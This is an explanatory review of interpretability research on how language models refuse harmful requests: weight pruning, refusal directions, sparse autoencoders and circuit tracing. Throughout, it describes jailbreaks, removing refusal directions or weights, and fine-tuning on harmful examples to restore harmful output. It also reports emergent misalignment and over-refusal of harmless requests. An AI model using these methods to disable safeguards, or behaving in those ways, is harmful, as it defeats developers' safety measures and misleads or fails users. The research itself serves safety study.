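A model that refuses everything gives no harmful answers, so Orgad and colleagues had to get past refusal before they could measure anything. They used known jailbreaks, mostly with requests from HEx-PHI, a set of harmful prompts that played no part in the search. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, a classifier that gives 0 to a refusal or a useless answer and 1 to a specific, fully compliant one. These are some of the average scores before and after the deletion, for three instruction-tuned models:

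| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 invented exchanges placed before the request | 0.43 → 0.24 | 0.29 → 0.02 | 0.24 → 0.01 |
| Request in various languages, with a role-play instruction | 0.24 → 0.001 | 0.15 → 0.001 | 0.34 → 0.002 |
| Earlier fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.30 → 0.04 | 0.20 → 0.08 | 0.22 → 0.15 |

Harmful output fell in every row, but not at every setting. With 16 invented exchanges instead of 256, the pruned Llama model scored slightly higher for harmful output than the original (0.245 against 0.218).

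In the hardest test, Orgad and colleagues combined two attacks, deleting the weights behind refusal and supplying the opening words of a compliant answer. Under this double attack, pruning lowered the Llama model's score from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46, so two of the three could still produce a good deal of harmful text. On AdvBench prompts reserved for tuning, pruning had achieved reductions of 92% to 97% under the same attack, while lowering results on a trivia test by up to ten percentage points. The final settings gave higher priority to preserving utility, which may explain part of the gap, but results on prompts resembling those in the search also seem to overstate how well pruning works on others.

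Some of the pruned models' answers were warnings, and others were just one letter repeated. Because of such meaningless answers, Orgad and colleagues decided against using a list of phrases to judge answers in the test with invented exchanges.

Two controls tested whether the choice of weights mattered. In the first, they deleted random weights, matched to the originals in number, size and position in the network. Neither harmful output nor general ability changed. In the second, they kept the top-ranked weights and deleted the next group on the list. Harmful output fell again, though by less, and the difference was largest under the strongest attack. The deleted set is therefore a good choice, but it does not include everything a model uses to write harmful answers. Another selection rule might find different weights. In work on models instructed to lie, *Resisting Harmful Instructions through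 Training-Free Weight Editing* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that subtracting ranked lists and ranking by one graded contrast chose almost entirely different weights, and that the graded contrast worked better.

Llama's ordinary abilities declined slightly. Its accuracy dropped from 0.68 to 0.64 on trivia and from 0.63 to 0.58 on the six reasoning tests that Wei and colleagues used. The reasoning drop was roughly a fifth of the model's margin over chance. These losses are much smaller than those the heavier deletions of 2024 usually caused, but they are noticeable given how few weights were removed.

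### Many harms, and a control with facts

Orgad and colleagues checked whether different harms share weights by running the search on one type of harmful request and testing the pruned model on another. They removed any prompt that belonged to both types, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. Removing the weights found from malware requests alone also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, and the other pairings gave similar results. The weights found for different harms overlapped more with one another than with those found for trivia questions.

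A developer who wanted to remove only the ability to write malware would therefore struggle to do so with this method. We also can't tell from the transfer what the shared weights do. The model's training had discouraged every answer used in the search, so the weights might help the model continue any discouraged answer, whatever its topic, without encoding a concept of harm.

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether their method could isolate any ability. They repeated the search on 1,000 trivia questions, looking for the weights behind factual recall. As factual accuracy fell, the capacity for harmful answers fell roughly in proportion, so the method did not isolate factual recall. They conclude that the separability of harmful output is a real feature of the models and not something their method would find for every ability.

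The comparison is useful but uneven. Harmful answers usually need facts, so damaging factual recall is likely to spoil them, whereas few trivia questions require skill at writing threats. A narrow harmless ability, such as writing recipes or limericks, would have been a fairer control. Orgad and colleagues accept that other abilities may also be cleanly separable.

Narrow skills have proved hard to remove in other work. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) used further training, rather than pruning, to try to remove Qwen3-8B's skill in Perl while keeping its skill in Python and Bash. Perl was a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill. When they edited a single layer, all five runs reached the target without excessive damage, but training on eight examples then restored at least half of the lost skill. When they edited more layers, at most two runs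 in five reached the target without excessive damage.

### What preference training changes

Orgad and colleagues suspected that safety training causes harmful answers to depend on their own set of weights. They tested this on OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. For each copy, they looked for the largest reduction in harmful output on AdvBench prompts that they could get by deleting weights without lowering trivia accuracy by more than ten percentage points. They always supplied the opening of a compliant answer, and for the last three stages they repeated the test with the refusal weights deleted as well.

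| Last stage of training | Cut in harmful output | Cut with refusal weights also deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47.1% | not tested |
| Midtraining | 54.7% | not tested |
| Long-context training | 77.6% | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning seemed to work mostly by making the model more likely to break off and refuse. Once refusal was removed, much of the harmful output came back. This did not happen when the model was pruned after preference training. Orgad and colleagues infer that training first installs a refusal mechanism and later, perhaps through preference optimisation, concentrates the production of harmful answers in fewer weights.

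The result depends on how much damage one allows. OLMo's trivia accuracy starts at about 0.44, so a ten-point drop is nearly a quarter of it. In the April version of the paper, the strictest limit was a tenth of the starting accuracy, or about four and a half points. With refusal removed, the cuts at that limit differed little between stages: 29% after supervised fine-tuning, 37% after preference optimisation and 29% after reinforcement learning. Each stage also builds on the one before, so later copies have had more training overall. Orgad and colleagues say that only a controlled experiment could isolate the cause.

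The evidence from other models is mixed. Within a five-point limit and with refusal intact, pruning cut harmful output by 92% in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and by 48% in its pretrained version. In Qwen2.5 14B, however, it cut harmful output by 96% in the tuned version and 94% in the pretrained one. Orgad and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data included examples of refusal, and the pretrained model did refuse or add warnings in 48% of cases. Size also mattered in the Qwen2.5 family, where they could not separate harmful output from utility at 1.5 billion parameters and separated them most cleanly at 14 and 32 billion.

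### Producing harm, refusing it and recognising it

Neurologists use the term "double dissociation" for cases where one patient has lost ability A but kept B, and another has lost B but kept A. This suggests that the two abilities rely on different mechanisms. Orgad and colleagues apply the same test to language models by deleting either the weights behind harmful answers or the weights behind refusal, then measuring both behaviours. They also ask the model to judge whether a request is harmful and explain why.

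| Model | Weights deleted | Harmful output | Refusal rate | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Quality of explanation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.55 | 85% | 99% | 2% | 4.6 |
| | Harmful answers | 0.04 | 99% | 100% | 32% | 4.2 |
| | Refusal | 0.73 | 6% | 99% | 39% | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | None | 0.17 | 100% | 99% | 0% | 5.0 |
| | Harmful answers | 0.00 | 100% | 90% | 8% | 3.9 |
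| | Refusal | 0.78 | 4% | 63% | 0% | 3.7 |

Producing harmful answers and refusing to give them can each change without the other. This is good evidence against the idea that one set of weights governs both on a single scale from refusal to compliance.

The ability to recognise and explain harm also survived, but less completely than Orgad and colleagues suggest when they call it nearly full. After the deletion, Llama called about a third of the harmless requests harmful. Apart from the refusal rates, the figures for models that kept their refusal weights come from tests in which Orgad and colleagues wrote the first words of the answer. Without that help, the pruned Qwen model refused 99% of requests to explain why something was harmful, up from 1%, and would not answer 91% of the yes-or-no questions, so it would be of very little use to a content moderator.

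Recognition may also survive for a reason unrelated to harm. When Proud and Fram tried to remove geographical facts from two Qwen3 models, their deepest edits made the models much worse at ranking the true answer above false ones as a completion. Yet when they asked a yes-or-no question about each candidate, the true answer always ranked first. (These edits also did more damage elsewhere than they had intended to allow.) Recognising a correct answer is often easier than producing one, so a model with partial damage to almost any ability could still recognise correct answers.

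The August revision adds a search for where the two sets of weights lie. Orgad and colleagues took the weights they had already selected and deleted only those in a run of consecutive layers. For refusal, a run of five to seven layers, 11% to 16% of the model's layers, was enough to match the effect of deleting the full set. In Llama 3.1 8B, the run was layers 12 to 16 of 32. For harmful answers, Llama needed a run covering half its layers, and in the Qwen models even half did not reproduce the effect. The few weights behind harmful answers therefore appear to be spread across many layers. A shorter run could still exist, because the researchers deleted only weights from their original list and did not search for new ones within a few layers.

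### Side effects and relearning

Standard tests of ability can miss damage close to the target. Orgad and colleagues therefore wrote a set of harmless questions about personal finance, a subject in which models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. After the deletion, the share of these questions that the Llama model answered at length fell from 86% to 12%, and the share it refused rose from 2% to 70%. The Qwen models seldom refused outright, but the 14B version apologised in 73% of its replies, though in most cases it then answered the question.

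Deleting these weights would be a poor fix for the hospital with the painkiller question, because it increases refusals of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, which the developer is trying to reduce.

The deletion also does not last if somebody can train the model. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples restored much of the harmful output, as measured by StrongREJECT. Orgad and colleagues argue that the restored answers are often empty. They had a second language model rate how useful each answer would be to a wrongdoer, on a scale from 1 to 10. After the same fine-tuning, unpruned models had a median rating of 9, and pruned models were rated lower. For instance, when asked to develop a tool that writes fake reviews, a pruned model gave only a name and a one-sentence description, while the unpruned model listed features and supported sites.

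StrongREJECT scores barely reflect such differences and can even reverse them. When a prompt asked for a poem praising the Holocaust, the unpruned model wrote one and scored 0.36, while the pruned model wrote a condemnation and scored 0.47. The restored ability is therefore probably weaker than the scores suggest, but an attacker with more than 30 examples might well recover more of it.

Orgad and colleagues claim that the deleted weights are necessary for harmful answers, but not that they are sufficient. Even the necessity claim needs some qualification, because Llama kept about half its score under the double attack. The researchers present the pruning as a way to learn how models work, not as a defence ready for use.

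### Bad advice that spreads

A shared set of weights might also explain emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. If training on harmful medical advice strengthens weights that also produce other kinds of bad advice, the model should give more of those too. Deleting those weights before fine-tuning should then limit the spread.

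Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples of bad medical advice and had it answer 1,000 further medical prompts. They scored each weight in the original model by its contribution to these answers, deleted the highest-scoring weights, and fine-tuned the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples. They then asked both fine-tuned models open-ended questions, and counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it was badly misaligned, coherent and unrelated to medicine. When asked for help by a person who had had enough of their husband, the unpruned model suggested stealing from him to gain leverage, while the pruned model suggested a break or couples therapy.

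The deletion substantially reduced emergent misalignment, while deleting random weights did not. In most cases it worked about as well when the weights came from another domain, such as risky financial advice or dangerous sports. The pruned models still learned the narrow behaviour, giving bad advice on medical prompts as readily as unpruned ones. The deleted weights thus seem to affect how far the behaviour spreads, but the model can learn the behaviour without them. Ordinary ability usually declined only slightly, although one of the Qwen2.5 14B models became significantly worse at coding.

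When Orgad and colleagues instead deleted the weights behind answers to harmful requests, emergent misalignment fell only occasionally, and by much less. So the "unified mechanism" in the paper's title is at least two mechanisms. One set of weights supports answers to many kinds of harmful request, and another helps bad advice spread from one subject to others.

### A competing account of where the gate is

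Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, approach harmful answers through activations. They pair each harmful prompt with a nearly identical harmless one, such as requests for a tutorial on making a bomb and on making a book. They run both prompts, then run the harmful one again with the activations of one component replaced by those from the harmless run. The indirect effect of component $M$ is

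$$\mathrm{IE}(M) = |P_{hf} - P_{hl}| - |P^{*}_{hf}(M) - P_{hl}|$$

where $P_{hf}$ and $P_{hl}$ are the model's probabilities for the next token after the harmful and harmless prompts, $P^{*}_{hf}(M)$ are the probabilities after the swap, and the bars add up the differences over all tokens. A positive value means that the swap brought the output closer to that of the harmless run.

In six models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, the effect was near zero in the middle layers, positive in the late layers (mainly through the MLPs), and negative in the last layer. Ganguli and Moraffah propose that early layers detect whether a prompt is harmful, late MLPs prepare both the answer and a signal of harm, and a sparse set of neurons in the last layer acts as a gate, using that signal to let the answer through or refuse.

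The evidence for the gate is weak. No small block of neurons had a statistically significant effect. This has been interpreted as a sign of sparsity, but an effect spread thinly over thousands of neurons would look the same. The two-stage account of signal and gate relies on the single bomb-and-book pair in one model. For that pair, swaps in the late layers changed the most likely next token from "calor" to "shelter" or a line break, none of which is recognisable as the start of a refusal or of bomb-making instructions. The measure also can't distinguish a change in harmfulness from a change in topic, and a bomb and a book differ in both.

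The layer results are puzzling. Everything a transformer computes after a given layer depends only on the residual stream that leaves it. If two prompts have the same number of tokens, replacing that stream with the harmless prompt's at every position should reproduce the harmless output exactly, so the effect should be large and positive at any layer. Values near or below zero suggest that the swaps replaced less than the full stream, or that many of the paired prompts differed in length.

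Both studies distinguish recognising harm from responding to it, but they disagree about where refusal happens. Orgad and colleagues could remove refusal by deleting weights in a few layers. These layers were near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B and somewhat later in Qwen2.5 32B, but never near the last layer. Orgad and colleagues have stronger evidence because they changed the model and scored whole answers, whereas Ganguli and Moraffah mostly measured shifts in a single token. Ganguli and Moraffah recommend precise interventions on the late MLPs, but when they steered the three most influential late layers towards harmlessness, the model's defence improved by only about 4%.

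## Reading and altering activations

Deleting a weight changes how a model handles every text, which makes it hard to tell what the weight was doing for one request. Many researchers therefore leave the weights unchanged. They record the activations while the model reads a prompt, alter some of them, and check whether the answer changes. Most of this work on refusal studies the refusal direction.

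### From two averages to a direction

To find a refusal direction, researchers pick a layer and a token position, and record the residual stream there for a set $H$ of harmful prompts and a set $B$ of harmless ones. They average each set and subtract:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

where $h(x)$ is the residual stream for prompt $x$. Features that are equally common in both sets, such as the length of the prompts, roughly cancel out. Any systematic difference remains, whether or not it has to do with refusing.

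A real residual stream has thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two harmful prompts give (4, 3) and (6, 5), which average to (5, 4). Two harmless prompts give (1, 1) and (3, −1), which average to (2, 0). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives $r = (3, 4)$. Dividing $r$ by its length, 5, gives the unit direction $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$.

The dot product with $\hat r$ measures how strongly a prompt expresses the direction. A new harmful prompt at (5, 5) scores $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 5 = 7$, and a harmless one at (2, 1) scores 2. Removing the direction means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it:

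$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r = (5,5) - 7\,(0.6,\,0.8) = (0.8,\,-0.6)$$

The new point scores zero, and its component perpendicular to $\hat r$ is unchanged. Adding $r$ to the harmless prompt gives $(2,1) + (3,4) = (5,5)$, the same point as the harmful prompt, so later layers would receive the same input for both. In a real model, thousands of other dimensions stay unchanged, so the activations still represent a question about yoga as being about yoga.

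Removing the direction on harmful requests tests whether it is necessary for refusal, and adding it on harmless requests tests whether it is sufficient.

### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave the first broad demonstration, using 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in average activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, at every layer and each of the fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's message. They then kept the candidate direction that most affected refusal on a separate set of prompts while least disturbing the model's other behaviour.

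Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction at every layer made them refuse far fewer and often give unsafe answers, according to both a phrase list and a safety classifier. Adding the direction at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, for example, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga could be dangerous.

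Other abilities hardly changed. In Llama 3 70B, accuracy fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on a general-knowledge test and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics after the removal. But every model did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where Llama 3 70B fell from 61.8% to 59.5%. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

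The effect was less uniform than the title suggests. On HarmBench prompts, removing the direction from Llama 2 7B gave an attack success rate of 80% with no system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), but only 23% with the model's default one. The corresponding figures were 63% and 4% for Llama 2 70B, and 75% and 79% for Qwen 7B. Something in the Llama 2 models could therefore still produce safe answers after the direction was removed. Arditi and colleagues found that the wording of the system prompts did not fully explain the difference between the two model families.

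They describe their result as a proof that such a direction exists, and concede that it might represent harm or danger rather than refusal. Averaging cannot settle this, because the harmful prompts are mostly the ones that a model refuses. Some later researchers use a different contrast. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for example, compares prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not. The two contrasts group prompts differently when a model refuses a harmless request, such as the nurses' question about painkillers.

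### Cones of directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They started from a random direction and adjusted it until it met three conditions: removing it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it left answers to harmless requests unchanged. Removing the optimised directions did less damage than removing the difference of averages. In Gemma 2 9B, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 61.1% to 56.7% with the optimised direction removed, and to 52.8% with the difference of averages removed. Some of the side effects in the 2024 experiments therefore came from computing the direction by averaging.

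They then looked for whole families of directions. A cone consists of all the combinations

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

(leaving out zero), where the $b_i$ are at right angles to one another. With $b_1 = (1,0)$ and $b_2 = (0,1)$, the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane, which includes the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. When they sampled 256 directions from each cone, the weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions than smaller ones did.

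However, a single mechanism can produce a cone. Suppose the two-number model refuses whenever its numbers add up to more than 6. It refuses the prompt at (5, 5), but complies if we remove the first axis, which gives (0, 5), the second, which gives (5, 0), or any direction between them. Adding five units along any of these directions to the harmless prompt at (2, 1) raises the sum to at least 8, so the model refuses. Every direction in the quarter-plane therefore passes both tests, although the model applies only one rule.

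Wollschläger and colleagues therefore asked whether their directions were independent. Removing one of two perpendicular directions still weakened the other in later layers, because the layers in between mix the two. They proposed a condition stricter than being perpendicular, based on the cosine between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the cosine between the residual stream and the other unchanged in every layer.

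They found several directions that approximately met this condition. Each new one had less effect on refusal than those before it, but more than a random direction. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together disabled refusal more often, and removing four or more had a greater effect than removing the original direction. Removing several versions of the original from different layers did not produce this gain. They also checked that the model's input could affect these directions. Strings of characters optimised to suppress the first independent direction got harmful answers 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did.

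This is good evidence that several separable signals contribute to refusal. It is weaker evidence about how many decisions the model makes, because a single rule can combine separate signals, as it does in the two-number model. The researchers also trained every direction to reproduce refusals and harmful answers that they had generated with the original direction, so the search favoured mechanisms with similar results. They acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have hidden more distinct mechanisms.

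### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that chat models refused far fewer harmful requests when the prompt lacked the fixed tokens that follow the user's message, even though the request was complete. They therefore compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

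Cases where a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one help show whether its activations reflect the request's harmfulness or the model's decision to refuse. In these cases, activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the full prompt grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. The difference between the two groups' average activations gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. Zhao, Huang and colleagues report that the cosine between these directions is only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

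Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so they needed another test to separate the two. They followed each request with the question of whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". These are the results for their two illustrative requests:

| Request | No intervention | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
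| How to make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the model's verdict in both cases. Zhao, Huang and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction triggers refusing words without changing the model's underlying judgement. The bomb example supports the first part of this conclusion, since the refusal direction produced a "No" that amounts to calling a bomb harmless. The second part is less certain, because if the refusal direction promotes the word "No" regardless of the question, the answer about the cake would have stayed the same even if the model's judgement had changed. The test shows that the two directions have different effects, but not that the refusal direction leaves the judgement unchanged.

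A reader commenting on an online summary of the paper objected that answering "No" to a question is not a refusal. The researchers agreed that their refusal direction may be shallower than the concept of declining, and may simply elicit words that express refusal. According to the summary, harmfulness directions differ more across categories of harm than refusal directions do. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an exploratory study of Olmo 3 7B, also found that the directions for different harms did not merge into one during training. It warns that such directions in general can separate harmful from harmless prompts very well on familiar data by relying on superficial wording, but do worse on new data.

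*HARC* (2026), by other researchers, also reports separable harmfulness and refusal directions, and proposes training that couples them. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact, whereas *HARC* describes attacks as suppressing both before the model begins its answer. The two findings may concern different jailbreaks.

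The division is also consistent with the weight deletions by Orgad and colleagues, after which models could usually still recognise harmful requests but could no longer refuse them. If the hospital's painkiller question behaves like the wrongly refused prompts in this study, the model represents it as harmless by the end of the question, and the error arises between that point and the start of the answer. A developer could check this by comparing the activations at the two positions. If the activations at the end of the question already resembled those for harmful requests, the repair would have to start earlier.

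### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, such as questions that lack information or ask what the model had for breakfast. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to zero.

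Most of these directions start from the same average of harmless prompts. If the averages for two kinds of refusal are as far from each other as each is from that starting point, the three points form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions meet at 60 degrees, where the cosine is 0.5. A cosine of 0.5 therefore means that typical pairs of refusals differ from each other about as much as they differ from harmless prompts. The safety refusals were more alike and formed a separate group from refusals due to missing information or lack of ability.

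Yet when Joad and colleagues added the directions, they had much the same effect. As the strength increased, the models refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, until they refused nearly everything. This similarity is partly due to the very high strengths used in the main results, because the directions' effects can't be told apart once a model refuses everything. But the directions also followed the same trade-off at weaker strengths. Only the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen 7B failed, leaving the refusal rate at about the 50% built into the test set.

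The directions did affect the wording. Directions from questions that treat the model as a person produced statements about not being human, and those from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Several safety directions produced moral judgements. Liu and colleagues similarly found 50 neurons that changed the form of a refusal but rarely led to compliance.

Removing directions gave a different picture. The table lists the share of previously refused requests that each model no longer refused after the removal:

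| Prompts used to compute the direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Help with crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 0.9% | 14.5% | 3.1% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| A mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Most of the specialised directions transferred poorly, but the direction in the bottom row succeeded even though it is also a single direction. This suggests that the 11 kinds share a large component, which is hard to estimate accurately from a narrow sample of prompts. The low figures for general safety are hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper, where removing a safety direction almost eliminated refusals of safety-related requests but left 30% to 50% of other refusals in place. They are also much lower than the 2024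 experiments would lead one to expect, since a direction from a general set of harmful prompts disabled most refusals there. The number of directions a study finds evidently depends on which prompts it uses and on whether it adds or removes the directions.

### Sparse autoencoders

To find out what such directions consist of, many researchers use sparse autoencoders. A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by assigning them to directions that are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, explain in their survey. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that tries to undo this packing. It turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers $z_j$, nearly all of them zero for any given text, and rebuilds the vector from them:

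$$x \approx b + \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector and $d_j$ is the direction for feature $j$. The training objective favours features that reconstruct activations accurately using few active features at a time. Researchers then look at the texts that most activate a feature and give it a label, such as "requests for weapons". The features are not a neutral inventory of what the model contains. Barez and colleagues list several known failures, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start.

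Joad and colleagues applied existing autoencoders to Gemma and Llama models and selected features that were active much more often on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. A few of these features recurred across the 11 kinds of refusal, while a larger number were specific to one or a few kinds, such as a feature for legal disclaimers. Amplifying ten of the selected features together increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, while amplifying ten random features had a much weaker and less regular effect. The shared features could plausibly explain why such different directions have similar effects when added.

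Their labels need some care because another language model helped write them, and several shared features looked like features for harm in one data set and for the model's limitations in another. The researchers also read the activations only just before the answer, where signals about refusing are likely to be stronger than signals about the request. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) used the same technique and, according to Joad and colleagues, found separate sets of features for harm and refusal. Joad and colleagues also mention a 2026 study by Prakash and others of "hydra" features, which stay inactive until earlier refusal features are suppressed. A single ablation can miss this kind of redundancy.

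### Tracing refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*Circuit Tracing*, by researchers at Anthropic, goes further with a method for working out how features affect one another. The researchers train a replacement for the model's MLPs, built from features that are easier to interpret than neurons, and run the resulting model on a single prompt. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token, and draw the results as a graph. The replacement does not match the original MLPs exactly, so the graph includes error nodes that make up the difference but have no interpretation. The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers test it by suppressing or boosting features in that model and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

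In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, using a replacement with 30 million features. They prompted the model to write an advertisement for cleaning with a mixture of bleach and ammonia, which gives off toxic gas. It refused, though it would advertise either product alone. Its refusals usually begin with "I", so the researchers traced backwards from that word.

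Across prompts, Lindsey and colleagues found a chain with two main stages. Features for particular dangers, such as software backdoors, were active in many kinds of text, including ordinary web pages. They fed into more general features for harmful requests, which led to a refusal. These general features were active mostly in conversations where a user asked for something harmful. In 200 further harmful prompts, several dozen features repeatedly influenced the refusal. They fell loosely into groups by meaning, which the researchers consider more consistent with a cone than with a single direction. The researchers suspect that the model learns about separate dangers in its initial training, and that later training connects them to a common refusal.

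When asked which sport an invented person plays, Haiku apologised because of "can't answer" features that appear to be active by default. A famous name activates features for known people, which suppress the "can't answer" features. When the researchers boosted the known-people features for the invented name, the model made up a sport. Refusals of harmful requests and admissions of ignorance may therefore look similar but depend partly on different features. The separate groups of directions in Joad and colleagues' study also suggest this.

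Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure covers all subjects, not only refusal, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small part of the mechanism. The method takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so the graphs don't show why a head attended to one word and not another. They also don't show why a feature stayed inactive, which is often what matters when a safeguard fails.

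Both gaps showed up in a study of a jailbreak that hid the word *bomb* in a word puzzle. Haiku solved the puzzle, began to comply, and refused only at the start of its next sentence. The graph did not show why the refusal features were inactive at first. The researchers guessed that the model had failed to combine the word with the request for instructions. In support of this, boosting a feature for making a bomb caused an immediate refusal, while boosting more general bomb features raised the probability of refusal to only 6%. Features for the start of a new sentence also seemed to prompt the late refusal. Switching them off while holding the attention patterns fixed made the model refuse more directly, but when the patterns could change too, it kept complying. The important step therefore depended on attention, which the graph leaves out.

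### Back to single neurons

Researchers build replacement features partly because they believe individual neurons mix unrelated concepts, but some still work with single neurons. On 9 November, the interpretability platform Neuronpedia announced in its blog *The Residual Stream* (2026) a catalogue of 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from its community. Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that MLPs are already fairly sparse and tractable.

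If most neurons had a single clear function, a developer could more easily guess what else might break after editing a neuron involved in refusal. But a general catalogue of neurons does not identify which ones matter to refusal, or show that those have only one function. A neuron that contributes to one concept in some texts and another in others would be a poor target, because a change to its weights applies to every text.

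A neuron that has only one function may share it with many others. Chen and colleagues needed 20,000 neurons to recover most of a model's safety. Much of the evidence on refusal also points to attention, and Balsam expected researchers to need other tools for that.

### Why a direction is not a location

A developer who knows the refusal direction still doesn't know which parameters to edit. The residual stream is a sum, so a prompt's score on the direction is a sum too:

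$$\hat r \cdot h_L = \hat r \cdot h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \hat r \cdot \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \hat r \cdot \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

where $h_0$ is the original token vector, and $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ are the updates from layer $\ell$. A score of 7 could come from one attention head that adds 7, or from 70 heads that each add 0.1. The direction would be the same in both cases.

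Any matrix that writes to the residual stream can contribute to the refusal direction. In Llama 2 7B, these are the token embedding table, 32 attention output matrices and 32 MLP down matrices, which together hold about 2.1 billion weights, almost a third of the model. Each also writes information unrelated to refusal. Other weights in later layers read the direction and turn it into words.

Arditi and colleagues measured the terms of the sum in Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of their models, and picked out the eight attention heads that contributed most. These heads normally attended to the user's instruction. When the researchers appended a string of characters optimised to defeat refusal, the heads attended to the string instead, and their contribution fell sharply. This comes closer to locating refusal, but they studied only one string in one model. The measurement also identifies only the components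 that write the signal, not the earlier ones that supply it. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* uses the derivative of the refusal direction with respect to activations in early layers to trace the signal back, and finds features there related to the content of the prompt.

If the nurses' question and a poisoner's question both produce a refusal through the same direction, weakening the components that write or read that direction would affect both refusals. An edit that changes only one refusal has to act where the model's activations for the two questions still differ, and the refusal direction alone does not show where that is.

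## Whether separate searches find the same place

A developer can check a search for the weights behind refusal by running it again with different prompts and comparing the two lists of weights. If the lists match, the result probably reflects the model and not just the prompts. If they differ, the method may be unreliable, but the model may also have no single place for refusal, or several sets of weights that can each produce it. Research on neural networks in general gives reasons to expect some disagreement even from a sound method.

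### Features that share neurons

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) explains that when a network represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to respond to several features. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. It works because only a few features are active at a time.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a network to compress five artificial features, some more important than others, into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually all active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored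 all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

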